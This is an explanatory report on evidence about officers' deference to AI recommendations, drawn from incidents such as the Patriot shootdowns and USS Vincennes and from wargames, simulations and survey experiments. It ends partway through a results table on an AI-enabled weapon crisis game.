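# When Officers Defer to AI Recommendations: Evidence from Wargames and Simulations

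## What the studies test and how deference is measured

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use such systems to identify aircraft, propose targets, allocate supplies and generate courses of action, which are the options a staff presents to a commander. Over decades of research, studies have found that people make two opposite mistakes with advice from machines. They sometimes follow a wrong recommendation when they could have known better, which most studies call automation bias, and sometimes reject a correct one, which most studies call algorithm aversion. Researchers use wargames, simulations and survey experiments to test how often officers, cadets and civilians make these mistakes in military tasks. Some of these studies also test whether AI advice changes decisions about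 escalating a conflict to a more violent or dangerous level.

Militaries already use several such systems in war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, describe Ukraine's Delta, which pools battlefield sensor data, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. The US Maven Smart System uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. With it, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand staff in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days. This speed puts pressure on officers to check recommendations faster, because examining each one at the old pace would lose most of the time saved.

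Armed forces commonly keep a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. One reason is that people are still responsible for what their machines do, and US policy accordingly calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The other reason is to prevent errors. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes preventing mistaken shootdowns as an essential job of human operators in air defence.

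A person's approval prevents a mistake only if that person can detect a wrong recommendation and stop it. Oversight is substantive when the reviewer can do this, and nominal when the rules require approval that would rarely change the outcome. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that merely putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that human intervention can add errors. For example, F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can.

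### The Patriot shootings and the USS Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

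The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, the Patriot software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

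Trust was one cause among several. The Army had programmed Patriot with criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although it needed to cover only the missiles Iraq might have. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could see little of the wider air picture. The investigators also faulted the rules of engagement, the orders governing when force may be used, for not preventing a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft.

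After that shooting, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby and left the system in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and later assessed the shootings for the Army, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars*. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The Tornado case is the closer parallel to the experiments, because nobody in the F/A-18 case weighed a recommendation and accepted it.

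Patriot's missile warnings were less reliable than its crews supposed because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. The US Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had mislabelled only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, and close to a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which never came, and recommended more operator control.

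The USS Vincennes case shows the opposite error, in which people disregard correct data from a system. On 3 July 1988 this US Navy cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with about 290 people on board, during a gun battle with Iranian small boats. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracks with other data and displays them to the crew. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the system's recordings to establish that the airliner was climbing steadily in its assigned corridor and sending the code that the airport tower had given it. Yet a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the altitude on his console. He later explained that "data to me doesn't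 mean anything, because I reacted to people".

In 1988, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Many retellings simplify the case, including *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Early in the flight, an operator's set also misled the crew by picking up a signal, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. So the crew disregarded correct altitude data that fitted badly with what they already believed, rather than rejecting a recommendation that identified the aircraft as an airliner.

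According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the aircraft reported as descending was not the airliner but another plane, and the crew had confused their track numbers. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the same explanation. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged the contact to be an airliner but did not say so, because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, given the Vincennes captain's other evidence and the few minutes he had.

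### Four outcomes of a recommendation

Experiments reduce such cases to whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Kahn and colleagues code their results this way, which gives four outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Under-use (algorithm aversion) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-deference (automation bias) | Correct rejection |

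Over-deference means following a wrong recommendation when the person could have known better. Under-use means rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Calibrated reliance is a pattern, across many decisions, of following advice more often when it is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. Someone who accepts or rejects every recommendation is not calibrated, even when the results happen to be good.

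The condition that the person "could have known better" matters because an operator who has only the system's label has nothing to check it against. Kahn and colleagues therefore looked for automation bias only in trials where the screen showed enough to verify the answer. It is unclear whether the Tornado case meets this condition. The crew followed a wrong label, but with missing codes, poor communications and only a minute to act, they may have had little chance of discovering the error.

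Under-use of automation can be as harmful as over-deference. Hawley warns that operators who distrust the automation can lose a battle against a large salvo of missiles because they do not let it fire in time.

Over-deference takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as the Tornado's attackers did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a radar operator misses an incoming aircraft that the software did not flag. Omissions fit the table only if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing needs attention. To measure them, an experimenter has to include trials in which a threat is present but the system raises no alert. Experiments that show a recommendation in every trial and test whether participants follow it can detect only errors of commission.

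### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. It can overstate deference because people often reach the same answer as the system on their own. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore distinguishes agreement from reliance and points to measures that compare a person's answers before and after the advice. Most experimenters can make this comparison because they ask for an answer, show the advice, then ask again.

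This procedure yields the switching rate, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula:

switching rate = answers changed to match the advice ÷ answers that at first disagreed with it

Some researchers divide by all decisions instead, which produces a lower figure from the same behaviour, so the denominator needs checking before any comparison between studies. A switching rate also mixes good switches with bad ones. To separate them, researchers calculate two error rates:

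over-deference rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-use rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

*Knowing About Knowing* narrows these further, to cases in which the person and the system at first disagree and one of them is right. It measures how often the person switches when the system is right and how often the person keeps their original answer when the system is wrong. A calibrated person scores high on both. These figures come closest to isolating the effect of the advice, though they leave out everyone who made the same mistake as the system before seeing its answer.

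Asking people for a first answer can also distort the measurement, because they may then defend that answer. What looks like distrust of the machine may be ordinary confidence in their own judgement, and Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure of algorithm aversion cannot separate the two. The procedure also does not match every real task. The Patriot crew saw the software's label on the screen from the start, rather than first studying an unlabelled track and forming their own opinion.

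Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer estimates that an enemy unit has 40 vehicles, the system says 60, and the officer settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.75, because the officer moved three quarters of the way to the system's estimate. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it in full. The measure is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. It also doesn't show whether the person was right to follow the advice. In this example, the officer's revised estimate is more accurate than the first if the unit really has 60 vehicles, but less accurate if it has 35.

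In crisis games, nobody can say with certainty which response is right, so researchers give AI advice to only some players and compare how far the two groups escalate. If 30 of 100 players order a strike without the AI and 45 of 100 order one with it, the advice raised the rate by 15 percentage points, assuming players were assigned to groups at random. This shows that the advice influenced players, but not that they deferred too much, since the extra 15 may have had good reasons to strike. The difference could also be zero even when the advice influenced players, because it could make some bolder and others more careful.

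### A worked example

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes, and 900 of the recommendations are right. Officer A accepts all 1,000. Officer B examines each one and rejects 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but also 90 of the 900 right ones.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 1,000 (100%) | 830 (83%) |
| Wrong strikes | 100 | 20 |
| Missed targets | 0 | 90 |
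| Over-deference rate | 100% | 20% |
| Under-use rate | 0% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 890 |

Officer B prevents four fifths of the wrong strikes but makes ten fewer correct decisions than Officer A. Officer A, who checks nothing, would therefore score slightly higher on overall accuracy, which many experiments report. B avoids 80 wrong strikes but misses 90 more targets than A, so B's approach is better if one wrong strike is worse than 1.125 missed targets. Most commanders would presumably accept that trade where a wrong strike may kill civilians or friendly troops.

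The acceptance rate shows very little of this. A perfect officer, who followed every right recommendation and no wrong one, would accept 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent, which is a higher rate than the careful Officer B's. An officer who accepted all 100 wrong recommendations and 800 of the right ones would also have a rate of 90 per cent, but would make 100 wrong strikes and miss 100 targets. A high acceptance rate may mean that the officer is inattentive, or simply that the system is good. Researchers can tell which only by looking at the wrong recommendations separately.

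If Officer A could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the only choices were to accept them all or reject them all. Rejecting them all would have avoided 100 wrong strikes but missed 900 targets, so accepting them all was better unless a wrong strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. The fault would then lie with whoever gave the officer no way to check the recommendations.

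A system that is right nine times in ten is also hard to study, because a participant who sees ten recommendations will get about one wrong one, too few to estimate that person's error rate. Many experimenters therefore make the advice wrong far more often than any armed force would tolerate. This may make participants look more careful than they would be in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people commit more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

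### What each kind of study can show

The evidence comes from wargames, individual simulations, survey experiments and attitude surveys. A wargame is a structured exercise in which human players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Free play can show how advice travels through a staff, who questions it and what players do that the designers did not expect. The path of advice mattered on the Vincennes, where the false altitude passed from a petty officer to an adviser and then to the captain. But error rates are hard to measure in wargames because there are usually few games, each unfolds differently, and decisions seldom have a known right answer. Individual simulations put one person at a screen to make many short decisions with known answers. They measure over-deference and under-use directly, but leave out the staff, the long hours of routine and most of the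 consequences. Survey experiments randomly assign each respondent one version of a scenario or piece of advice, so a difference between groups can be attributed to the one thing that was changed. Hundreds of people can take part, but they usually judge a described situation in a few minutes. Attitude surveys record whether people say they trust AI and what they say would make them trust it more.

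People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how they act on its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly without ever assessing its advice. In the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets and civilians reported nearly equal trust in AI but differed clearly in how often they followed its mistakes. Few participants in this research are officers. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

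## Planning wargames and exercises with an AI assistant

Unlike the Patriot crew, staff officers writing a plan have hours rather than a minute, can argue with one another, and usually have the documents they need to check a machine's work. Since 2025 the US armed forces have run many staff exercises with AI assistants. The organisers mostly measure how many plans the staff produce and how long they take, and few record whether officers accepted a bad recommendation or rejected a good one.

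### Two games at the US Army War College

The clearest account of a staff following a bad plan comes from Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*. They describe two exercises from July 2025 in which players used Donovan, an assistant made by the company Scale AI. It ran OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on a classified network. (A large language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and drafts plans in ordinary language.)

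The War College had already tried Donovan in May 2025, in what its *Issue Papers* calls the first classified wargame on war plans for a theatre army, the headquarters that runs Army forces across a whole region. The College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* reports that the players found Donovan lacked the computational and geographical abilities that military planning needs. Donovan produces probable text and has no built-in means of calculating, but checking whether a plan fits the available forces and supplies takes some arithmetic. The May game therefore gave some warning of what went wrong in July.

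With that experience in mind, the organisers of the game on 18 July initially discouraged the team from using AI. The players were on a course for theatre army staff, and their scenario concerned US Army Pacific. The organisers allowed Donovan while the game was still in an early phase, and the team immediately asked it for solutions. It returned a plan that looked sound but did not account for resource limits, and the team built on it. About thirty minutes into play, the players realised that they did not have the resources to carry it out. Even then, one member deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted, but so late that it nearly lost the game.

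This was over-deference as defined earlier, because the players could have found the flaw sooner and eventually did. The member's remark is more worrying than the original mistake, because by then the players knew about the flaw and one person still counted the machine's approval as a reason to carry on. That approval was worth very little, since the objection was about resources and Donovan had left resources out of the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf do not record how the other players replied.

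In the other exercise, on 1 July, students on the basic course for Army strategists had to propose a US policy in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so an AI's opening suggestion does not always determine the result. Donovan may still have made the proposal more aggressive than it would otherwise have been, but Wilcox and Metcalf describe no group that did the exercise without it for comparison.

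Afterwards the lead facilitator pointed out that the students had left out Taiwan, which neither Donovan nor the scenario materials had raised. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot perform abductive reasoning, which they define as drawing inferences about a situation that has no precedent. The exercise shows only that the AI did not fill this gap. People have written a great deal about Taiwan and conflict between the United States and China, so the omission may reflect what the students asked Donovan rather than what it was capable of producing. The facilitator had also noticed students neglecting Taiwan ever since it dropped out of the news, which makes it doubtful that the AI caused the gap. Planning is slower than watching a radar screen, but a staff that relies on an assistant to find gaps can easily make the same error of omission by assuming there are none when the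 assistant reports none.

### Anchoring and the order of work

Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the 18 July mistake to anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. A plan can anchor a staff more firmly than a single number because it contains many assumptions about which unit leads, what moves first and how much of everything is available. The staff then spends its time improving that plan instead of comparing it with others, and the more work people put into it, the less they want to start again.

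Planners can notice a conflict in an AI plan sooner if they sketch their own plan before reading it. Suppose a force has eight transport ships and the AI plan requires twelve. If the planners sketch their own plan first, they count the ships early, and twelve looks wrong as soon as they read it. If the same planners, with the same information, read the AI plan first, they may spend half an hour dividing twelve shiploads among their units and discover the shortage only when somebody tries to assign real ships.

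Wilcox and Metcalf therefore advise planners to think a problem through before putting it to an AI, and to stop using the AI whenever they start to lose their grasp of the plan. As a rule for oversight, this has drawbacks as well as benefits. Working first takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, and planners can become attached to their own first draft and reject a better one. Simply delaying use of the AI may also achieve little. The July team had to wait for Donovan but went straight to it when it became available, and there is no sign in the account that the players had a plan of their own by then.

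This one game shows that trained staff can accept an unworkable machine-generated plan even when they have time and the relevant information, and that someone can keep defending the plan after its flaw comes to light. It also suggests a mechanism that an experimenter could test.

One game can't establish how often this happens. Even if the War College had picked the team at random, one occurrence in one game would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 per cent. The evidence is also skewed because people are more likely to write up games in which something memorable happened. The cause is uncertain too, since human planners also forget resource limits when they work without AI. To isolate the effect of anchoring, the War College would need to randomly assign many teams to see the AI plan first, see it after drafting their own, or work without it, and then count the flawed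 plans that survived in each group. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has produced more quantitative data through its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week events in Las Vegas. Software teams build a tool for one part of battle management, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them tasks, try it in a simulated conflict. The Air Force held three of these events in 2025.

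| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Identify possible actions against a target or other object | Match weapons to targets | Build a full course of action |
| **People alone** | Baseline run | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| **With AI tools** | Decisions seven times faster | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| **Published quality** | AI errors on par with human errors | AI errors on par with human errors, some options unworkable | Best AI 97% viable, people 48% |

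In DASH-1, US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions. Because the unaided run came first, some of the gain may be due to practice. The account also reports that the software's errors were on par with human error, but that finding does not show what the battle managers did when the software was wrong.

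The best-known DASH-2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiment. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". That makes the AI about 400 times faster per plan, or about 120 times faster if the extra plans are ignored. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), describing recommendations as sixteen times faster. The two officers may have been measuring different systems or different stretches of the work, but neither explained his calculation.

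Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and the faults were hard to see. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. An officer who checked only that the weapon could reach and destroy the target would have approved the plan. Catching the mistake required knowing the weather and how the weapon finds its target.

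The general's warning is compatible with the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), which describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both can be true because people also make unworkable plans. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. The developers had only two weeks to write the code.

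The number of plans is also a difficulty. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, one person would need nearly 17 hours to look at 6,000 solutions. The tools therefore ranked their recommendations, and a battle manager could start from the top of the list. This makes it more important that the first few plans are valid than that the whole list is. A good ranking would move unworkable plans down. But if the software ignores cloud both when it writes plans and when it ranks them, a plan to use an infrared weapon that is useless that day could still come first.

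DASH-3 added British battle managers and required complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, refuelling and the suppression of air defences. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote. The organisers observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output presented as fact).

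The Air Force judged viability itself. Henley's account lists risk, fuel, time, force mix and routing among the factors the AI plans accounted for, which gives some idea of what a valid plan had to get right. It does not give a scoring scale, identify the judges or indicate whether they knew which plans came from a machine. It also omits the number of plans behind each percentage, so readers cannot work out how much the figures might vary if the experiment were repeated.

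Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems spanning several services, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of weapon performance, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered much of it. The AI systems received the same material, but the company with the 97 per cent score first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

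The comparison is also between the best of several AI systems and a single overall figure for people, so the best human crew may have scored much higher than 48 per cent and the weaker AI systems much lower than 97. The result is still impressive for software built in a fortnight. It is good evidence that AI can beat hurried people at planning with unfamiliar equipment, but much weaker evidence that it can beat specialists using systems they know.

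### Good plans and caught errors

A high viability score does not reveal whether officers catch the plans that fail. The number of bad plans that get through depends on two things:

share of plans that are bad and approved = share of plans that are bad × over-deference rate

If 97 per cent of a system's plans are viable and an officer approves all of them, three bad plans in every 100 get through. Three also get through if only 70 per cent are viable and the officer stops nine in ten of the 30 bad ones. The outcome is equally safe in both cases, but in the first the officer's check contributes nothing, and any fall in the software's quality would directly affect operations. The DASH results include the share of viable plans for some systems, but never the share of bad plans that officers stopped.

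The Air Force may hold some of the missing data. Its 711th Human Performance Wing recorded operator performance, workload and teamwork during DASH-2, but the official release gives no figures. The organisers could measure the over-deference rate fairly simply by putting plans they know to be unworkable into the ranked list and counting how often battle managers choose them.

That rate could be high in a setting like DASH-3, because a battle manager who forgets a missile's range while writing a plan may well forget it while checking one. But spotting a fault in a finished plan can be easier than writing a sound plan from scratch. The experiment did not test which effect is stronger.

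First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived at DASH-3 sceptical but came to trust the tools more, describing some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She expected to correct the plans, so she was not accepting them blindly. However, she was still starting from the machine's draft, which is also how the Donovan team got into trouble.

A follow-up in May 2026 joined the tools for all three tasks into one sequence. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, writes that the organisers told operators to stress-test the AI's decision logic and report its limitations to developers sitting behind them. This is a promising way to find software faults, but it differs from asking a tired officer to approve or reject a plan during a battle. Henley gives no count of faults found or of plans approved or rejected. One captain said that his team needed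 50 minutes to an hour for one task without the tool and could complete five or six in that time with it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that data analysis was continuing.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later 2026 sprint in which software measured the runs with and without AI in real time. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during play, which would be a good test of whether officers notice when a recommendation is out of date. Henley reports no results on plan quality or deference.

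### Officers who questioned the output

Exercises at the US Army Command and General Staff College in Kansas come closer to recording what officers accepted and rejected. On 12 November 2025, 32 officers in two groups wargamed a campaign in the Indo-Pacific with an AI agent built on Vantage, an Army data platform. The officers wrote the plans, and the AI estimated the results of carrying them out. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) reports nine full turns in under three hours, while groups using traditional methods completed two at most.

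The officers repeatedly overrode the AI. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of missile salvos, corrected loss estimates that looked too optimistic, and stopped it from moving supply units without orders. But in the sixth turn, the AI's output showed a critical fuel shortage at a staging base before the officers responsible for supply had noticed it.

So these officers corrected some wrong outputs and used at least one correct one, which is roughly what calibrated reliance would look like. Without counts of the AI's mistakes and the officers' corrections, nobody can tell how well calibrated they were. Ten corrections would be excellent if the AI had made eleven mistakes but poor if it had made fifty. The officers checked each result in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds, but the output typically ran to 800 to 1,200 words, which takes most people three to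 five minutes to read. Unless they had studied it beforehand, they could have checked only a few points. The account also comes from instructors and students who took part and want the college to adopt the method in every planning exercise.

Another game at the college shows how hard it can be to tell good reliance from bad. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) recounts the game, in which a friendly battalion of three companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. The AI estimated that the battalion would keep 75 per cent of its combat power and the enemy would be reduced to 40 per cent. The staff thought this far too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The AI cited the air and artillery support assigned to the battalion, which the officers had assumed would have little effect.

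They then reran the turn with weaker support:

| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The article treats this as proof that the AI's original logic was sound, but all four numbers came from the same model, and the table would look just as orderly if that model overrated air power throughout. The reruns do show that its estimates moved in a sensible direction, and the officers learned that they had been making an assumption without noticing it. An independent check would have required a hand calculation from the doctrinal tables, a separate simulation or results from comparable battles. There was reason to want one, because the AI had consistently favoured friendly forces earlier in the same game when the staff gave it detailed prompts. The officers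 may well have been right to change their minds, but without a known answer there is no way to tell whether they used the AI correctly or deferred to it too much.

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes an exercise in which a student group at the college had no intelligence officer and used Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic. As 40 scripted reports came in, the group had to work out which of five courses of action the enemy was following. Claude judged one line of attack 60 to 65 per cent likely and another 30 to 35 per cent likely. The students gave more weight than Claude did to bridging equipment on the second route. They could have had Claude change its estimate at once, but they let it stand to see which view later reports would support.

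Making two separate estimates avoids the danger seen in the 18 July game, where the team adopted the machine's plan. The commander can see where the estimates disagree and resolve the difference. The benefit depends on someone later comparing both estimates with what the enemy did, and Noll and McConnell do not say who was right about the bridges.

AI can also reduce the number of people available to disagree. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), a staff of 14 students spent about five hours analysing a mission, while two students with AI agents took about two hours. The article rates the AI-assisted briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on graphics. It acknowledges that polished AI text may hide trade-offs that a human staff would bring out through argument, but says human validation reduces this risk. The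 experiment compared products and hours, and did not test whether two people would catch the trade-offs that 14 might have argued about.

### Planners who left the AI out

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College often did not consult the AI at all. During the 2024–25 academic year, the college gave a small number of them a language model in four planning exercises, then looked at surveys and the supplier's usage data. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that students used it most in mission analysis, the early step in which planners work out what the task involves, and less once they had to develop and compare courses of action.

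Students also wanted the AI's help less in areas they knew well. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use the model when he was in charge of supply or information than when he worked on artillery. In the final exercise, more students held jobs that matched their training. They felt little need for the AI and often found its answers redundant, and many asked one another instead.

The college did not record whether the unused advice would have been right, so it is unclear whether this was under-use. An artillery specialist who ignores basic advice about artillery loses nothing. The pattern does carry a risk for oversight, because officers turned to the AI most readily in the fields where they were least able to recognise its mistakes. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed points in the planning process when teams must compare their work with the AI's. This would involve the specialists again,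 and could improve checking as long as they have their own work to compare.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division spent a year introducing language models to its staff sections, then chose to use them for some tasks but not others at a demanding training exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, explains that the staff did not use AI to develop courses of action because such models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The staff did use it to process more than 25,000 battlefield reports in ten days, support mission analysis and draft orders.

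Bell's judgement and the 97 per cent score from DASH-3 concern different tools, so they don't necessarily conflict. The Air Force's best system was purpose-built software working on carefully prepared data, whereas the brigade used language models trained on military doctrine. Since the staff developed its courses of action without AI, the exercise can't show whether the AI's advice on them would have been good or bad. AI did save time on warning orders, which give subordinate units early notice to start preparing. The brigade could issue one in under half an hour with AI, and Bell said the staff used the time it gained for more wargaming.

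## Crisis wargames that vary the AI in the scenario

The War College's July games had no comparison group. Some researchers avoid this problem by running the same crisis game many times, randomly varying one fact and comparing what the players choose. One such game varies a fact about an AI-enabled weapon on the players' own side, and another varies a fact about a rival state's use of AI. Neither game has an AI advising the players, so neither measures over-deference. They test how experienced people handle a crisis involving AI, and whether the AI makes them more willing to escalate.

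### How a wargame becomes an experiment

In an ordinary wargame, all the players get the same information, so a researcher can't tell which part of it led to a decision. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) addressed this by running parallel games that differed in a single detail. He studied drones rather than AI, and wanted to know whether a military retaliates less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone to Turkey in October 2015, but launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels a month later when Turkey shot down a crewed jet. But any two real incidents differ in many ways besides whether a pilot was aboard.

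Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, an invented state called Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The briefings were otherwise identical.

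All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, all three would fall in the crewed group by chance one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg counts each team as one observation because its members decide together, so he has seven observations rather than 28 and does not treat them as enough for statistical inference. He therefore gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers as a survey experiment. They also responded more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

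Note-takers' records of the teams' discussions help explain the difference. An officer on one drone team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," while an officer on a crewed team said, "The gloves are off." To Lin-Greenberg's surprise, players who lost a drone also worried a good deal about looking weak and looked for ways to deter another attack without striking, such as sending fighters to escort later drone flights.

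### The Stanford and Hoover game

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to an AI-enabled weapon, with 214 players in 48 teams. The players came from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government, and played deputy cabinet officials and senior commanders advising the US President.

The player briefing for the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023) describes a fictional crisis in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats, coastguard ships and fighters are crowding a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Militia members have fired light weapons at an American helicopter, and the US crews can no longer keep up with the number of possible threats. Their commander asks for permission to switch on an AI-enabled defence system that links all the ships' weapons, tells friend from foe and ranks targets. The system can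 fire by itself or wait for a person to approve each shot. According to the briefing, it is 25 to 30 per cent more effective when it fires by itself. It has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis.

The President's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. The first two favour a fast defence, and the third favours caution.

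In the first move, each team set rules of engagement by choosing any number of seven orders. Four covered when to shoot: fire at nearby Chinese vessels, hold fire unless fired upon, hold fire unless the President approves, or hold fire at all costs. The other three covered who controls the weapons: the AI chooses targets and fires, the AI chooses targets and a person fires, or people do both. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied what teams read about the AI's accuracy and the crew's training.

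In the second move, the President had used the weapon regardless of what the team had recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, it fired on militia vessels and killed Chinese citizens. The teams then chose a response from options ranging from diplomacy to invasion. This time, the game randomly varied China's reaction.

| What varied | One version | Other version | Effect on teams' choices |
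|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy (first move) | 70–85% | 95–99% | None detected |
| Crew training (first move) | Basic, mostly computer-based | Thorough, under high stress | None detected |
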